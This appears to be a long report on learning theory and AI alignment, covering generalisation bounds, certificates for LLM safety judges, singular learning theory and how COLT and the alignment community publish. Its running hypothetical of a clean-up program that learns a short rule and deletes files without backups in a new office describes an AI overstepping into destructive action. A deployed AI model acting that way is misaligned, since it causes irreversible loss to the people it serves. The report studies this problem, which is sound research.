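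They looked for an explanation in stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on a few examples at a time. In simple linear models, it tends to find the solution with the smallest weights among those that fit the data. But small weights did not reliably predict good results. Preparing images of handwritten digits differently cut the test error from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent, even though the size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390.

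None of this contradicts a theorem. The experiment changed only the labels, so it shows that an explanation of generalisation has to involve the data. Philosophers and theorists are still discussing what to conclude. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) starts from the observation that a learning algorithm can generalise well even if its class of models is not simple.

### The case against uniform convergence

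Theorists responded with bounds that depended on properties of the trained weights, such as how far they had moved from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how two of these bounds changed as the training set grew. They trained five-layer networks on images of handwritten digits. The test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training images, while the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the error would fall by about 70 per cent and the bounds would become more than six times as large. Bounds that grow while the error falls cannot fully explain why the network improves. These results used a batch size of one, meaning that the network adjusted its weights after every image, and the problem was less severe with larger batches.

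Nagarajan and Kolter blamed the method of proof, uniform convergence, which shows that on nearly every possible training set, training error is close to true error for all the hypotheses in a class at once. The proof for the clean-up program uses a version of this to limit the chance that any bad rule in the class survives. They tried the most favourable case for the method by restricting the class to the hypotheses that training actually produces, all of which had very low true error, and it still failed in their examples.

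One of the examples is a linear classifier. Each input has a few coordinates that reveal its category and a very large number that contain only random noise. Training fits the classifier's weights to the real signal, but also to the noise in the training examples. The noise in a new input is almost unrelated to the training noise, so the classifier is nearly always right on new inputs. But reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set makes the weights fitted to that noise push every example towards the wrong category, and the classifier gets all of them wrong.

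Reversed noise is exactly as likely as the original noise, so the reversed set is just as likely to be drawn as a training set. A uniform convergence bound can exclude a small share of possible training sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every hypothesis. Each hypothesis has its own reversed set, which it misclassifies, and there are too many of these sets to exclude. The bound must therefore cover a classifier whose true error is almost zero but whose error on one of the remaining training sets is 100 per cent, so the bound is nearly 1.

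The same thing happened with a real network. Nagarajan and Kolter trained one with 100,000 hidden units to tell which of two spheres a point lay on. The spheres were in 1,000 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.1. The test error fell steadily as they increased the number of training examples from about 4,000 to 65,000. But when they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of them. It had learnt a boundary that was right almost everywhere but bulged around each training point.

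These are constructed cases, and Nagarajan and Kolter noted that their result does not rule out uniform convergence for networks trained with explicit regularisation. Nor would it apply to a purely one-sided bound, if anyone found one. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the result is also compatible with the older theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for a class to be learnable. That theorem covers every possible source of data, whereas the puzzle about deep learning concerns one algorithm on one source.

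In the linear example, deleting the part of the classifier that responds to noise leaves a classifier with very few parameters and a good bound. Nagarajan and Kolter conjectured that earlier researchers had obtained strong bounds for modified networks because the modifications removed such noise. Most later progress has come from making networks smaller before computing the bound.

### Bounds for compressed models

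PAC-Bayes theory, which dates from the 1990s, replaces the size of the class with a prior over its members. The theorist must choose the prior before seeing the data, but it doesn't have to be true. A badly chosen prior makes the guarantee weaker without making it false, which avoids much of the 2014 dispute about priors. One common choice gives more weight to hypotheses with short descriptions. If a trained model compresses to C bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

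true error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The parameter count no longer appears in the bound. Written out at 32 bits per parameter, the network from the random-label experiment has a penalty of about 19, which makes the bound vacuous. If someone could compress the network to 10,000 bits without losing accuracy, the penalty on 50,000 images would be 0.26. Random labels don't compress, so a network that has memorised them has a long description and gets no useful guarantee. Unlike the VC dimension, the bound can therefore distinguish memorisation from learning a compressible rule.

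In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed an informative PAC-Bayes bound for a deep network with randomised weights. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first informative bounds for language models, the largest of which had more than 800 million parameters. The bounds treated each document as one example, and because there were far fewer documents than parameters, the models had to be compressed so severely that they produced ungrammatical text.

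In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues counted tokens instead, the words and pieces of words that a model predicts one at a time. Tokens in a document depend on one another, but a branch of probability theory often used in online learning can handle this. With 1.2 trillion tokens, rounding each parameter to one of four values was enough compression. For LLaMA2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model in real use, the bound showed that the model's first choice for the next token is wrong at most 47.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent for guessing. The bound for the 70-billion-parameter version was higher, at 58.3 per cent, because the penalty for its size was about three times as large, roughly 20 percentage points instead of 6.

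This guarantee covers only the passages in the data used for the calculation, not new ones. It bounds how well the model would do if the next token after each passage were drawn again. Lotfi and colleagues showed that this quantity closely tracks performance on other tasks across several sizes of GPT-2, an older model, but this is an observed correlation, not part of the theorem. They also found looser bounds for the versions of LLaMA that Meta had tuned for conversation. This is unsurprising, since the bounds measure how well a model predicts ordinary text, and those versions were trained to do something else.

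Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, asked why larger models don't overfit more. When developers divide their computing budget in the usual way, they train on about 20 tokens per parameter at every model size, so the number of parameters per token, the simplest measure of complexity, stays constant. But the losses of larger models vary less from token to token, and rounding their parameters does less harm. Both effects tighten the paper's generalisation bound. In a typical case, the bound is about 3.8 and the measured loss is 2. A loss of 3.8 is equivalent to choosing among 45 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2 to choosing among seven, while random guessing means choosing among 50,000. The bound is therefore informative but still loose. It also assumes some facts about trained networks that nobody has derived, including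 that larger ones are easier to round.

### Certificates for fine-tuned models

The newest results start from a finished model and compress only what further training changes. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied the method developers use to improve reasoning, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. Because the bound depends on the final model and not on how they found it, they could train a large add-on to a four-billion-parameter model, train a tiny add-on to imitate the result, and then round each parameter in the tiny add-on to one of five values.

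The tiny add-ons kept 84 to 97 per cent of the large ones' performance and compressed to less than a ten-thousandth of the size. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 per cent of the measured accuracy. It was also higher than the original model's accuracy, so the theorem shows that the model learnt something that carries over to new problems of the same kind.

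In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) applied the same approach directly to safety. They studied judges, which are models that decide whether another model's response is safe and which developers use to block harmful outputs. The smallest add-on for an eight-billion-parameter judge took 80 bits before further coding, about the same as ten letters of text. On BeaverTails, a set of about 300,000 labelled responses, the guaranteed error rates for five different judges ranged from 16.9 to 22.6 per cent. A standard add-on had an error rate 2.1 to 6.7 points lower on test data, but it took at least 800,000 bits to describe and its guarantee was vacuous.

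With 300,000 examples, the penalty for an 80-bit description is only about one percentage point, so nearly all of the guaranteed error comes from mistakes the judge actually makes. A better guarantee would therefore require a more accurate judge. A safety team might not want to rely on a judge that is wrong on one response in six, however certain that error rate is.

Developers can also certify a finished model much more simply, by testing it on examples kept out of training. With 10,000 such examples, elementary statistics gives 95 per cent confidence that the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error, however many parameters the model has. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge this alternative, but point out that labelled safety data can be scarce and that a held-out test does not help explain why one model generalises better than another. Their method lets developers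 use every example for both training and certification, provided the base model has not seen those examples before.

Both teams state the limits of their guarantees. The bound of Zhu and colleagues fails on a different kind of problem unless someone has labelled examples of it. The bound of Lamb and colleagues holds only if the judged model, its instructions and the mix of users' requests stay the same, so even a new system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) means computing the certificate again. Other methods have difficulties too. The bounds in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026), for example, loosen as networks get deeper.

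### Two separate complaints

Alignment researchers have complained that this theory did not explain why networks generalise, and that even a perfect bound would not cover distribution shift, such as the clean-up program's move to a second office. Progress on one of these problems need not help with the other.

This distinction came up in a 2021 online discussion between Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, and Abram Demski of MIRI. In a talk that year, Shah had said he did not expect formal learning theory to be relevant to making AI systems behave acceptably in new situations. Demski agreed with his criticisms of the classical theory but thought newer work could overcome them.

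Shah replied that his main complaint was that theorists had failed to explain neural networks. The same network can do well on real handwritten digits and also memorise digits with random labels, so an explanation needs some assumption about the real world, and theorists seemed reluctant to make one. Demski was puzzled that this mattered so much. He was bothered that the older theory supplied nothing usable in an argument for alignment, and he thought a theory might supply this without explaining why large networks succeed. Shah then clarified that he had meant only the work that tries to explain networks, not all theory.

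Demski's main example was infra-Bayesianism, a theory designed for alignment. In it, a hypothesis may describe only part of the world. The theory assumes that some partial description is good enough to act on, which is weaker than assuming that the learner can model everything. Shah accepted this as a reasonable assumption about reality. He still thought the work was not making much progress, though it might eventually help.

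Demski was right that the two complaints are logically separate, but Shah's demand is more relevant to alignment than it first appears. Many functions fit the training data, and a theory that explained why a network learns one of them would also help predict what the network does outside that data. For example, we might be able to predict whether a network trained in the first office would learn to check for backups. The compression bounds don't allow such predictions, because they certify a short description only once someone has found it, and both of the clean-up program's rules are short.

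### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory (SLT), a rival theory, addresses this question directly. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed it for more than two decades, using Bayesian statistics and geometry instead of the worst-case methods common at COLT. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that alignment requires SLT or something like it. Developers mostly shape a model's behaviour by choosing its training data, but the data do not determine how the model works inside.

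SLT's central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. Near a parameter setting that fits the data well, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks. Suppose a model has two parameters and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings with a loss below ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just w₁², the second parameter has no effect, and these settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. In a classical model, where every parameter matters, λ is half the number of parameters. In a neural network, many changes to the parameters leave the output the same, so λ can be much smaller.

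This matters because a Bayesian learner compares regions of parameter space by their total probability. After n examples, it prefers the region with the lower value of

n × loss + λ ln n.

The first term measures fit and the second measures complexity. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.001 higher than another, but its λ is lower by 10. The learner favours the simpler, less accurate solution until it has seen about 117,000 examples, then switches to the more accurate one. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares this switch to a phase transition in physics, such as water freezing. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that this is dangerous if the simpler solution is the misaligned one.

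Even more worryingly, when two solutions fit equally well, the loss terms in the formula cancel and the odds in favour of the simpler solution grow as n increases. For example, a neural network could learn the clean-up task in the first office, where the short rule and the correct rule always agree. If the short rule has the lower coefficient, more data from that office would make a Bayesian learner more confident in the wrong rule.

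Researchers can estimate λ in real networks and have used ideas from SLT to study how small language models develop during training. These models first learn which words tend to follow one another, then longer phrases, and later more complex patterns such as matching nested brackets. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues report that the theory has been a useful guide to these changes. This is some evidence for the theory, but it is still far from predicting how a large model will behave in situations its training did not cover.

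The largest acknowledged gap is that most of SLT's theorems are about Bayesian learners, whereas developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't necessarily find the parameters with the highest posterior probability. Hoogland describes the Bayesian learner as an idealised model of training whose predictions researchers have to check by experiment. The formula is also an approximation for large n, and λ depends on the source of the data.

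Joar Skalse, an alignment researcher, has made the more basic criticism that SLT does not explain generalisation in neural networks. A large volume of good parameters shows that a solution is easy to find, but not that it computes a sensible function. One could design a model in which a lookup table occupied most of the volume, and SLT would correctly predict that a Bayesian learner favours the table. Explaining why real networks do better also requires showing that their simple solutions match the regularities of the real world, which is much the same assumption that Shah said was missing.

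### Whether alignment is a special case

Learning theory has also guided deep learning in general much less than one might expect. The most useful quantitative rules for building large models are scaling laws, which researchers found by experiment. They train many models of different sizes, fit a curve to the losses, and extend it to larger amounts of computing power. One result is that a developer with ten times the computing power should use about three times as many parameters and three times as much data. Finzi and colleagues call such measurements extremely valuable in deciding how to allocate resources. They describe their own aim as "high-level understanding rather than algorithmic intervention" and take the fitted curves as a starting point.

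In 2016, Zhang and colleagues found that changing a network's architecture could bring larger gains than regularisation, the remedy that theory recommended. Hoogland compares the situation to that of steam engines, which engineers improved by trial and error for decades before thermodynamics explained them.

Theory has had more influence on training methods. In 2010 John Duchi, Elad Hazan and Yoram Singer presented AdaGrad at COLT, an algorithm that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately and has a regret bound. Adam, which became a standard method for training large networks, built on this idea from learning theory. Adam's regret proof later turned out to contain an error, but developers kept using the algorithm because it worked even without the guarantee.

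Alignment research neglects learning theory partly because deep learning does. Alignment researchers mostly come from the same field, work on the same models and read the same papers, so no special hostility to theory is needed to explain the neglect. The developer of an image classifier can measure its error on held-out photographs, and doesn't need a theorem to know whether it works. But alignment researchers who want to know how a model will act when it has more power than in any test have no such sample to measure, and the bounds recovered since 2017 don't provide a substitute.

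## 2018 onward: how each community publishes and what it counts as a result

Learning theorists send finished proofs to annual conferences, while alignment researchers mostly post their work online when they think it is worth discussing. In learning theory, a proof that a learner's regret grows more slowly than anyone had shown before counts as a result, even if nobody ever runs the algorithm. Alignment researchers count the description of a new way for training to go wrong as a result, even without a theorem. These differences make it hard for each group to find, check and reward the other's work.

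### A year at COLT

For its 2027 meeting in Tokyo, COLT will take submissions until 29 January and release reviews on 29 March. Authors have until 2 April to respond and will learn the decisions by 3 May, eight weeks before the conference opens. Anyone who finishes a paper in February must wait almost a year to submit it to COLT or send it elsewhere.

COLT limits the main text to 12 pages but allows appendices of any length, and authors must include every proof their results depend on. Reviewers judge the contribution mainly on the 12 pages, so the main text must contain enough of the argument to convince them. Authors may add experiments to support the analysis.

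COLT reviewers don't see authors' names. The area chair overseeing the reviews does, and may reveal them during the response period to a reviewer who asks and needs them to review the paper properly. Anonymity should help outsiders, and COLT encourages newcomers to submit. However, an author of each accepted paper must attend in person, which is harder for an independent researcher than for a professor with a travel budget.

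COLT's 2026 rules also let authors use language models for writing, mathematics and general research, and encouraged them to mention unusual contributions from the models, such as an imaginative proof. Authors remained responsible for every step. Reviewers could use models to understand technical points but could not enter the submission into them.

COLT also has a standard for the questions in its session on unsolved problems. Its *Call for Open Problems* tells authors to ask themselves whether a paper with the solution would be "a clear accept to COLT". Many alignment problems would not meet this standard. For example, "Will a powerful AI behave as it did when it was weak?" is not yet a mathematical question, and nobody can say exactly what would count as solving it. A theorist would first have to choose how to model the AI, the tests and the later environment, and that choice might largely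 determine the answer.

### What the titles show

COLT publishes its papers in Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR). The contents page of the 2026 volume, *The Thirty Ninth Annual Conference on Learning Theory*, lists 191 papers and five open problems. More than 30 of the papers have "optimal", "tight", "sharp" or "lower bound" in their titles. A lower bound is a level that no algorithm can beat, and it is tight if some algorithm reaches it. One of these papers, "A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice", studies a problem related to the one that Yudkowsky and Aaronson argued about in 2008. The learner again has expert advisers, but it sees only the outcome of the action it chose.

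By this report's count of titles, two of the 367 COLT papers from 2025 and 2026, about half of one per cent, concern alignment, safety or human feedback. Both are from 2026, and none is among the 176 papers in PMLR's *The Thirty Eighth Annual Conference on Learning Theory* (2025). One is about aligning a language model by generating several answers and keeping the best, and the other is about learning "safe" action models, which describe the effects of a planning program's actions. The count excludes a 2025 paper with "safely" in its title, which is about discarding input features from a model, and two 2026 papers with "alignment" in theirs, which are about matching up graphs or networks.

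A count of titles misses some relevant work. The 2025 volume includes a paper that Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy wrote as part of an alignment programme, and the 2026 volume includes Kosoy's "Ambiguous Online Learning". Other titles from 2026 mention distribution shift, predictors that may abstain, and the number of features a language model can store. These topics all matter for safety, whether or not the authors had safety in mind.

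The proceedings also omit workshops. COLT's *Workshop Day* lists a 2026 workshop on post-training, the stage at which developers turn a raw language model into an assistant, and another on learning in a world of AI agents. The count is therefore better evidence of how theorists present their work to one another than of what they study.

### The forum and the laboratories

The AI Alignment Forum opened on 29 October 2018, after a trial that, according to the EA Forum, began on 10 July. Its founders welcomed anything a researcher might bring up with a colleague in the lab or at a workshop, so a post could be a proof, a research plan or a half-formed objection.

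Only 50 to 100 people, from organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, could post directly to the AI Alignment Forum. A moderator at each organisation was to have the power to invite others. Everyone else could write on LessWrong, where a member might notice a good post and promote it to the forum. Members' own posts go up without review, according to *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*. The forum vets who can post and leaves readers to judge the work, whereas COLT's reviewers assess each paper without knowing who wrote it.

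The forum's first members were open to theory. Before the launch, 34 of them rated how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of everything they saw). New theory like that from MIRI or the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley scored 4.4, the highest of any category. Machine-learning research like that of the OpenAI and DeepMind safety teams scored 4.2, and informal discussion of research methods 4.1. Technical ideas that were likely to be interesting but had no clear connection to alignment scored only 2.2. A typical COLT paper would probably fall into this group unless somebody explained why it mattered to alignment.

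Laboratories publish much of their safety work as preprints, technical reports and posts on their own blogs. This lets them report an experiment on a current system within days and reach people who don't read conference proceedings. But laboratories choose which experiments to release, and outsiders often can't repeat them without access to the model.

The founders of the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal announced in 2026, wrote that a few online papers attract deep scrutiny while most get no expert review. The informal system can work well, as research on debate shows. Barnes and Christiano's forum post on obfuscated arguments contained no theorem, but it became the starting point for the 2025 debate protocol. Outside readers then repaired the protocol's faulty theorem. But most alignment papers don't attract theorists willing to check the proofs.

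### MIRI's decision to keep its research private

Less than a month after the forum opened, MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that the institute would keep most of its new results internal. Staff would publish a result only after an explicit decision, usually because they expected publication to improve safety in a specific way. In the update, Soares explained the policy with an unusual account of what counts as progress.

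MIRI aimed for "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. For example, a ten-year-old may be confused about how eight plus infinity can still be infinity, but a mathematics student can use the better concepts that mathematicians have worked out. Soares valued logical induction because it reduced confusion in this way. A few years earlier, nobody at MIRI could write down any theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, and logical induction provided one. He didn't expect machine-learning researchers to use the algorithm.

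Soares complained that no AI venue would accept a paper whose main result was that its authors had become less confused. Such results tend to sound obvious once stated. He also apologised that his papers for academic publication did "a pretty bad job" of explaining what had confused him. The reviewers in 2016 saw theorems that MIRI itself regarded mainly as by-products, which may partly explain their cool reviews.

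MIRI had several reasons for secrecy. It was in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas took time. Researchers also said they thought more freely at closed retreats, where they didn't have to worry about the consequences of sharing an idea. The most distinctive reason was that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Some insights would be harmless, like interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors but doesn't make any computation faster. Others might be like probability theory, which became central to machine learning. MIRI didn't think it could tell in advance which kind an insight would be.

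MIRI expected working in private to have substantial drawbacks. It would get less feedback from outsiders, donors would find it harder to judge the work, and recruiting would suffer. It also admitted that the case for its research rested mostly on abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. This is a serious problem for a group that works in private, because outside critics are one of the few ways to find out whether people who feel less confused are any closer to the truth, whereas anyone can check a proof line by line.

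Soares compared MIRI's early work to Michael Faraday's notes on electricity, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations. The comparison also supports the opposite policy of publishing research, since Faraday published his and Maxwell could build on it because he had read it.

The policy didn't cover all of MIRI's work, and Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski were publishing a series on the forum at the time about agents that are part of the world they reason about. But the policy did cover the new research, which included a search for an alternative to gradient descent, a subject on which learning theorists could have given expert advice. MIRI later shifted its focus to public policy and outreach (MIRI 2024), and outsiders have had little chance to judge what the private research achieved.

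### One paper with two titles

Researchers in Kosoy's programme, by contrast, submitted their mathematics to COLT. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) proved bounds for learners whose hypotheses describe the world only partly. They announced the same paper to alignment readers as "infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory". The abstract is almost identical in both places, but the title and surrounding text differ.

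The COLT abstract presents its framework as an extension of an existing one by Dylan Foster and colleagues, motivated by greater generality and a weaker, more realistic version of realizability. It lists two special cases in which the bounds improve on the best earlier ones, and notes that the upper and lower bounds don't match and that the paper doesn't address computational efficiency. A theorist can tell what is new and what remains to be done. The abstract mentions neither alignment nor infra-Bayesianism.

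The announcement for alignment readers focuses on the research programme behind the paper. Infra-Bayesianism and logical induction both came out of attempts to understand reasoning about mathematics with limited computing power, and the paper's algorithm combines ideas from the two. The authors wrote that this made them more confident of being "on the right path". That may be the most important thing about the paper for an alignment researcher deciding what to work on, but COLT reviewers had no reason to consider it, since a theorem is just as true if the programme behind it fails.

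The paper's reception also differed. The proceedings show only that COLT accepted the paper, which runs to 83 pages, most of them proofs. Online, one reader called it a major result, asked for an explanation that less mathematical people could follow, and was told to read the paper itself because its first 13 pages explain all the results. Another reader tried to restate the method as a story about a firm that trades shares, and a reply pointed out several mistakes. For example, the reader mistakenly thought the learner's predictions assumed that the unseen parts of the world were hostile.

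These comments helped people understand the paper, but none of them checked a proof. COLT's reviewers were better placed to check the proofs, but their reports are not public, and they had no reason to ask whether the theorem would make an AI system safer. Neither group was well placed to judge the whole argument, from the theorem to its use in alignment. The paper's title would also keep a theorist from finding it when looking through the 2025 proceedings for work on alignment.

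### What each standard catches

Reviewers applying COLT's standard are good at catching false theorems, rediscoveries and unnecessarily weak bounds. A specialist reviewer would probably have noticed the earlier work on delayed feedback that MIRI missed in 2016. But peer review can miss errors, such as the faulty regret proof for Adam, a popular training algorithm, which appeared at a major machine-learning conference.

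COLT's reviewers have less reason to ask whether a theorem's assumptions fit the systems people worry about. A tighter bound for an unrealistic model can be a good COLT paper, and mathematicians often have good reasons to study such models before harder ones. But if the model excludes traps or faked evidence, a tighter bound doesn't help an alignment researcher who needs to know about them.

Alignment's informal standard, by contrast, lets researchers raise a problem without a theorem or an experiment. Yudkowsky described the Context Change Problem in a blog comment, and in doing so identified a gap that better bounds would not have closed. But a plausible story can also circulate for years without anyone making it precise enough to refute. Claims based on experiments with current models are easier to refute, though they may not apply to the next model.

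Some work meets both standards. Leike and Hutter's theorem about AIXI appeared at COLT in 2015 and also showed alignment researchers that a popular ideal of rational action depended on an arbitrary choice. This was easier because AIXI already had an exact definition. Most alignment concepts lack one, and finding a good definition can be harder than proving a theorem from it.

### A journal for alignment

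The Alignment Journal aims to publish work that needs more careful checking than a blog post gets but that a machine-learning conference would probably reject, for example because it doesn't improve a benchmark score. Its first advisers included Aaronson, Hutter and Geoffrey Irving, who had all written about theory and alignment from different perspectives. Kosoy later became one of its eight senior editors, as did Tim Rudner, who co-wrote the bounds for safety judges.

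The Alignment Journal lists learning theory among the fields it especially wants to connect with alignment. A submission must make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. The claim can be a theorem or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". The editors also want negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea, if the authors can explain the failure. They will reject benchmarks, most research agendas, and reports of findings inside a model that make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. The journal's standard of precision is close to COLT's, but it also requires that some alignment researchers should find the paper the most valuable thing they could read now.

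The journal plans to pay its reviewers, which is rare in academic publishing. Under one proposed scale, a reviewer earns $100 plus $20 a page, twice that for an excellent review, and $100 for each week the review arrives ahead of a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper that arrives a week early would earn $600. One reviewer also writes a public summary of the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely audience, so that readers learn more than that it was accepted.

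The editors tested a simpler version on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, for about $850 per paper. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers responded more slowly after the conference. The reviewers had not yet received their payments, and there was no comparison group, so the trial provides little evidence about whether money improves reviews.

By autumn 2026, the journal was inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It is too new to tell whether theorists will treat a paper there as equal to one at COLT.

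### Careers, money and preprints

The founders of the Alignment Journal argue that existing venues give alignment researchers too little credit. Workshop papers don't count as formal publications for career purposes, and universities regard forum comments as informal, so experts who write careful reviews there usually get nothing for it. The founders stand to benefit if this diagnosis is accepted, but they seem to take it seriously, since they plan to provide the permanent identifiers and other formal records that universities expect. Good figures on pay and on how hiring and tenure committees weigh these kinds of publication are hard to find, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

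Researchers who want credit from both communities also have trouble publishing the same result twice. COLT generally refuses papers that are substantially similar to published work. The Alignment Journal will consider an expanded conference paper, but not one that only adds omitted proofs or extra background. A theorist who has published a theorem at COLT therefore can't get a second publication just by explaining to alignment researchers why it matters. That explanation will usually end up in a blog post, as it did for Appel and Kosoy.

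Alignment funders have sometimes evaluated research in place of peer reviewers. Open Philanthropy, for example, gave MIRI a larger grant in 2017 in large part because of one favourable review, which Open Philanthropy never published. MIRI said in 2018 that it could publish less partly because money had become less of a constraint. A young academic who needs publications to get a permanent job could hardly do the same.

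Both communities also depend on arXiv, the server where researchers post papers before or instead of peer review. In October 2026 it limited each submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions at a time, after a rapid rise in submissions. According to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, arXiv received more than 30,000 papers in a month for the first time in March, more than double the 2020 level. In an earlier statement quoted by 404 Media, arXiv attributed part of the increase to language models, which make papers "fast and easy to write".

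The cap should rarely affect learning theorists, because they write long papers and usually have co-authors. Haipeng Luo, for example, has at least six papers at COLT 2026, all with co-authors who could submit them. Laboratories and independent researchers who post many short reports are more likely to reach the cap.

Other restrictions may affect alignment more. arXiv had already responded to the flood by more strictly enforcing its rules on computer science review articles and position papers, 404 Media reported. Many alignment agendas are position papers. According to Times Higher Education, arXiv also bans authors for a year if they leave signs of unchecked AI output in a paper, such as a chatbot's offer to make changes. After the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept each of their new papers before arXiv will take it. Learning theorists have had such venues for decades, while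 conceptual alignment researchers are still building one.

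## 2018 to 2025: learning theory written for alignment

Since 2018 a few researchers have tried to prove the learning theorems that alignment lacks. Vanessa Kosoy began by trying to do without two assumptions behind most guarantees for agents, that the learner can recover from any mistake and that its hypothesis class contains the true environment. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter also tried to do without the first assumption, and Alexander Appel worked with Kosoy on the second. By contrast, three machine-learning researchers argued in 2020 that most algorithms then in use did not have the alignment problem.

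### Two doors

Suppose a learner can open only one of two doors. In one possible world, the room behind the left door gives a reward of 1 every day forever, and the room behind the right door never gives any. In the other, the rooms are swapped. The learner cannot observe beforehand which world it is in. If it opens the left door with probability p, it expects to lose a share 1 − p of the achievable reward in the first world and a share p in the second. These shares add up to 1, so its expected loss is at least half in one of the worlds. More computing power would not help, because the learner can find out which world it is in only by making the irreversible choice.

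*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) uses an example of this kind to show that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, has no regret bound because the environments it considers include both worlds.

Theorists usually avoid the difficulty either by assuming that the environment has no traps or by dividing time into episodes. In the episodic approach, they either reset the environment after each episode or measure each episode's regret from the state the learner has reached. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that an algorithm can have a good episodic regret bound and still enter every trap it encounters, because it keeps trying actions at random. This is acceptable in a video game but not for a spacecraft or a surgical robot, unless the algorithm can make all its fatal mistakes in a sufficiently accurate simulator.

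### Asking an adviser

Kosoy's remedy gives the agent an extra action that hands the current decision to an adviser. The adviser chooses from the same actions as the agent, and the agent watches what happens. Kosoy calls an adviser ε-sane if, in every situation, it never enters a trap and takes the best long-term action with a probability greater than ε. The adviser can otherwise be mediocre. In the two-door example, delegating once solves the problem. Steinhardt had sketched a similar "query programmer" action in 2014, and Kosoy proved a regret bound for it.

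The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and the adviser's habits. At regular intervals it draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, if any other hypothesis still on the list implies that the adviser would never take that action in that situation, the agent delegates to the adviser. It removes hypotheses whose probability has fallen below a threshold.

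This procedure needs few delegations because each one is informative. Suppose the clean-up program finds an old file with no backup and is considering two hypotheses. Under the first, deleting such files is best and the administrator does so more than 10 per cent of the time. Under the second, deleting them is a trap and the administrator never does it. The program delegates the decision to the administrator. A single deletion rules out the second hypothesis. Under the first, the chance that the administrator keeps 44 such files in a row is less than one per cent, so after a run that long the program can soon discard that hypothesis.

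Kosoy's bounds depend on the agent's horizon, roughly the number of rounds it plans for. Total regret grows no faster than the horizon to the power ¾, and the number of delegations grows like the horizon to the power ¼. Lengthening the horizon from 10,000 rounds to 100 million therefore cuts the bound on the share of reward lost by a factor of ten, while the total number of requests for help rises about tenfold.

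The constants are much less encouraging, because the bound on regret also grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2, a factor of 1,000 for a list of 100. Even if every other constant were 1, guaranteeing a loss of less than one per cent would take a horizon of 10^20 rounds. Kosoy had no doubt that other kinds of bound were possible and left them for later work. The theorem also requires finite numbers of states and actions, a horizon that the agent knows in advance, and a list of hypotheses that includes the true one.

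The hardest condition for a human adviser to meet is never making a fatal mistake. Kosoy has since sketched a version for fallible advisers, in which the AI only has to avoid making disaster more likely than it would be without its help.

### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, COLT 2020) cites Kosoy's bound and studies an agent for far more general environments. Each of the agent's world-models predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. The agent can have infinitely many world-models, as long as they could appear in a numbered list, and the set of all computable environments qualifies. The true environment must still be on the list.

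The agent updates the probabilities of its world-models by Bayes' rule, as AIXI does, but it chooses its actions differently. It takes the most probable models in order until their combined probability exceeds a fixed number β, the pessimism parameter. It then picks the plan with the highest expected reward under the worst of those models. Suppose it has four models and two plans:

| World-model | Probability | Reward from a familiar plan | Reward from a new plan |
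|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 30% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 8% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| D | 2% | 0.4 | 0 |

An agent with β = 0.5 considers only model A and picks the new plan. An agent with β = 0.95 considers A, B and C. At worst, the new plan earns 0.1 and the familiar plan earns 0.4, so this agent picks the familiar plan.

Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent can also defer to a mentor, such as a person. At each step it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its current beliefs, and calculates the reward the mentor would get. The mentor chooses the action if that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case reward is zero.

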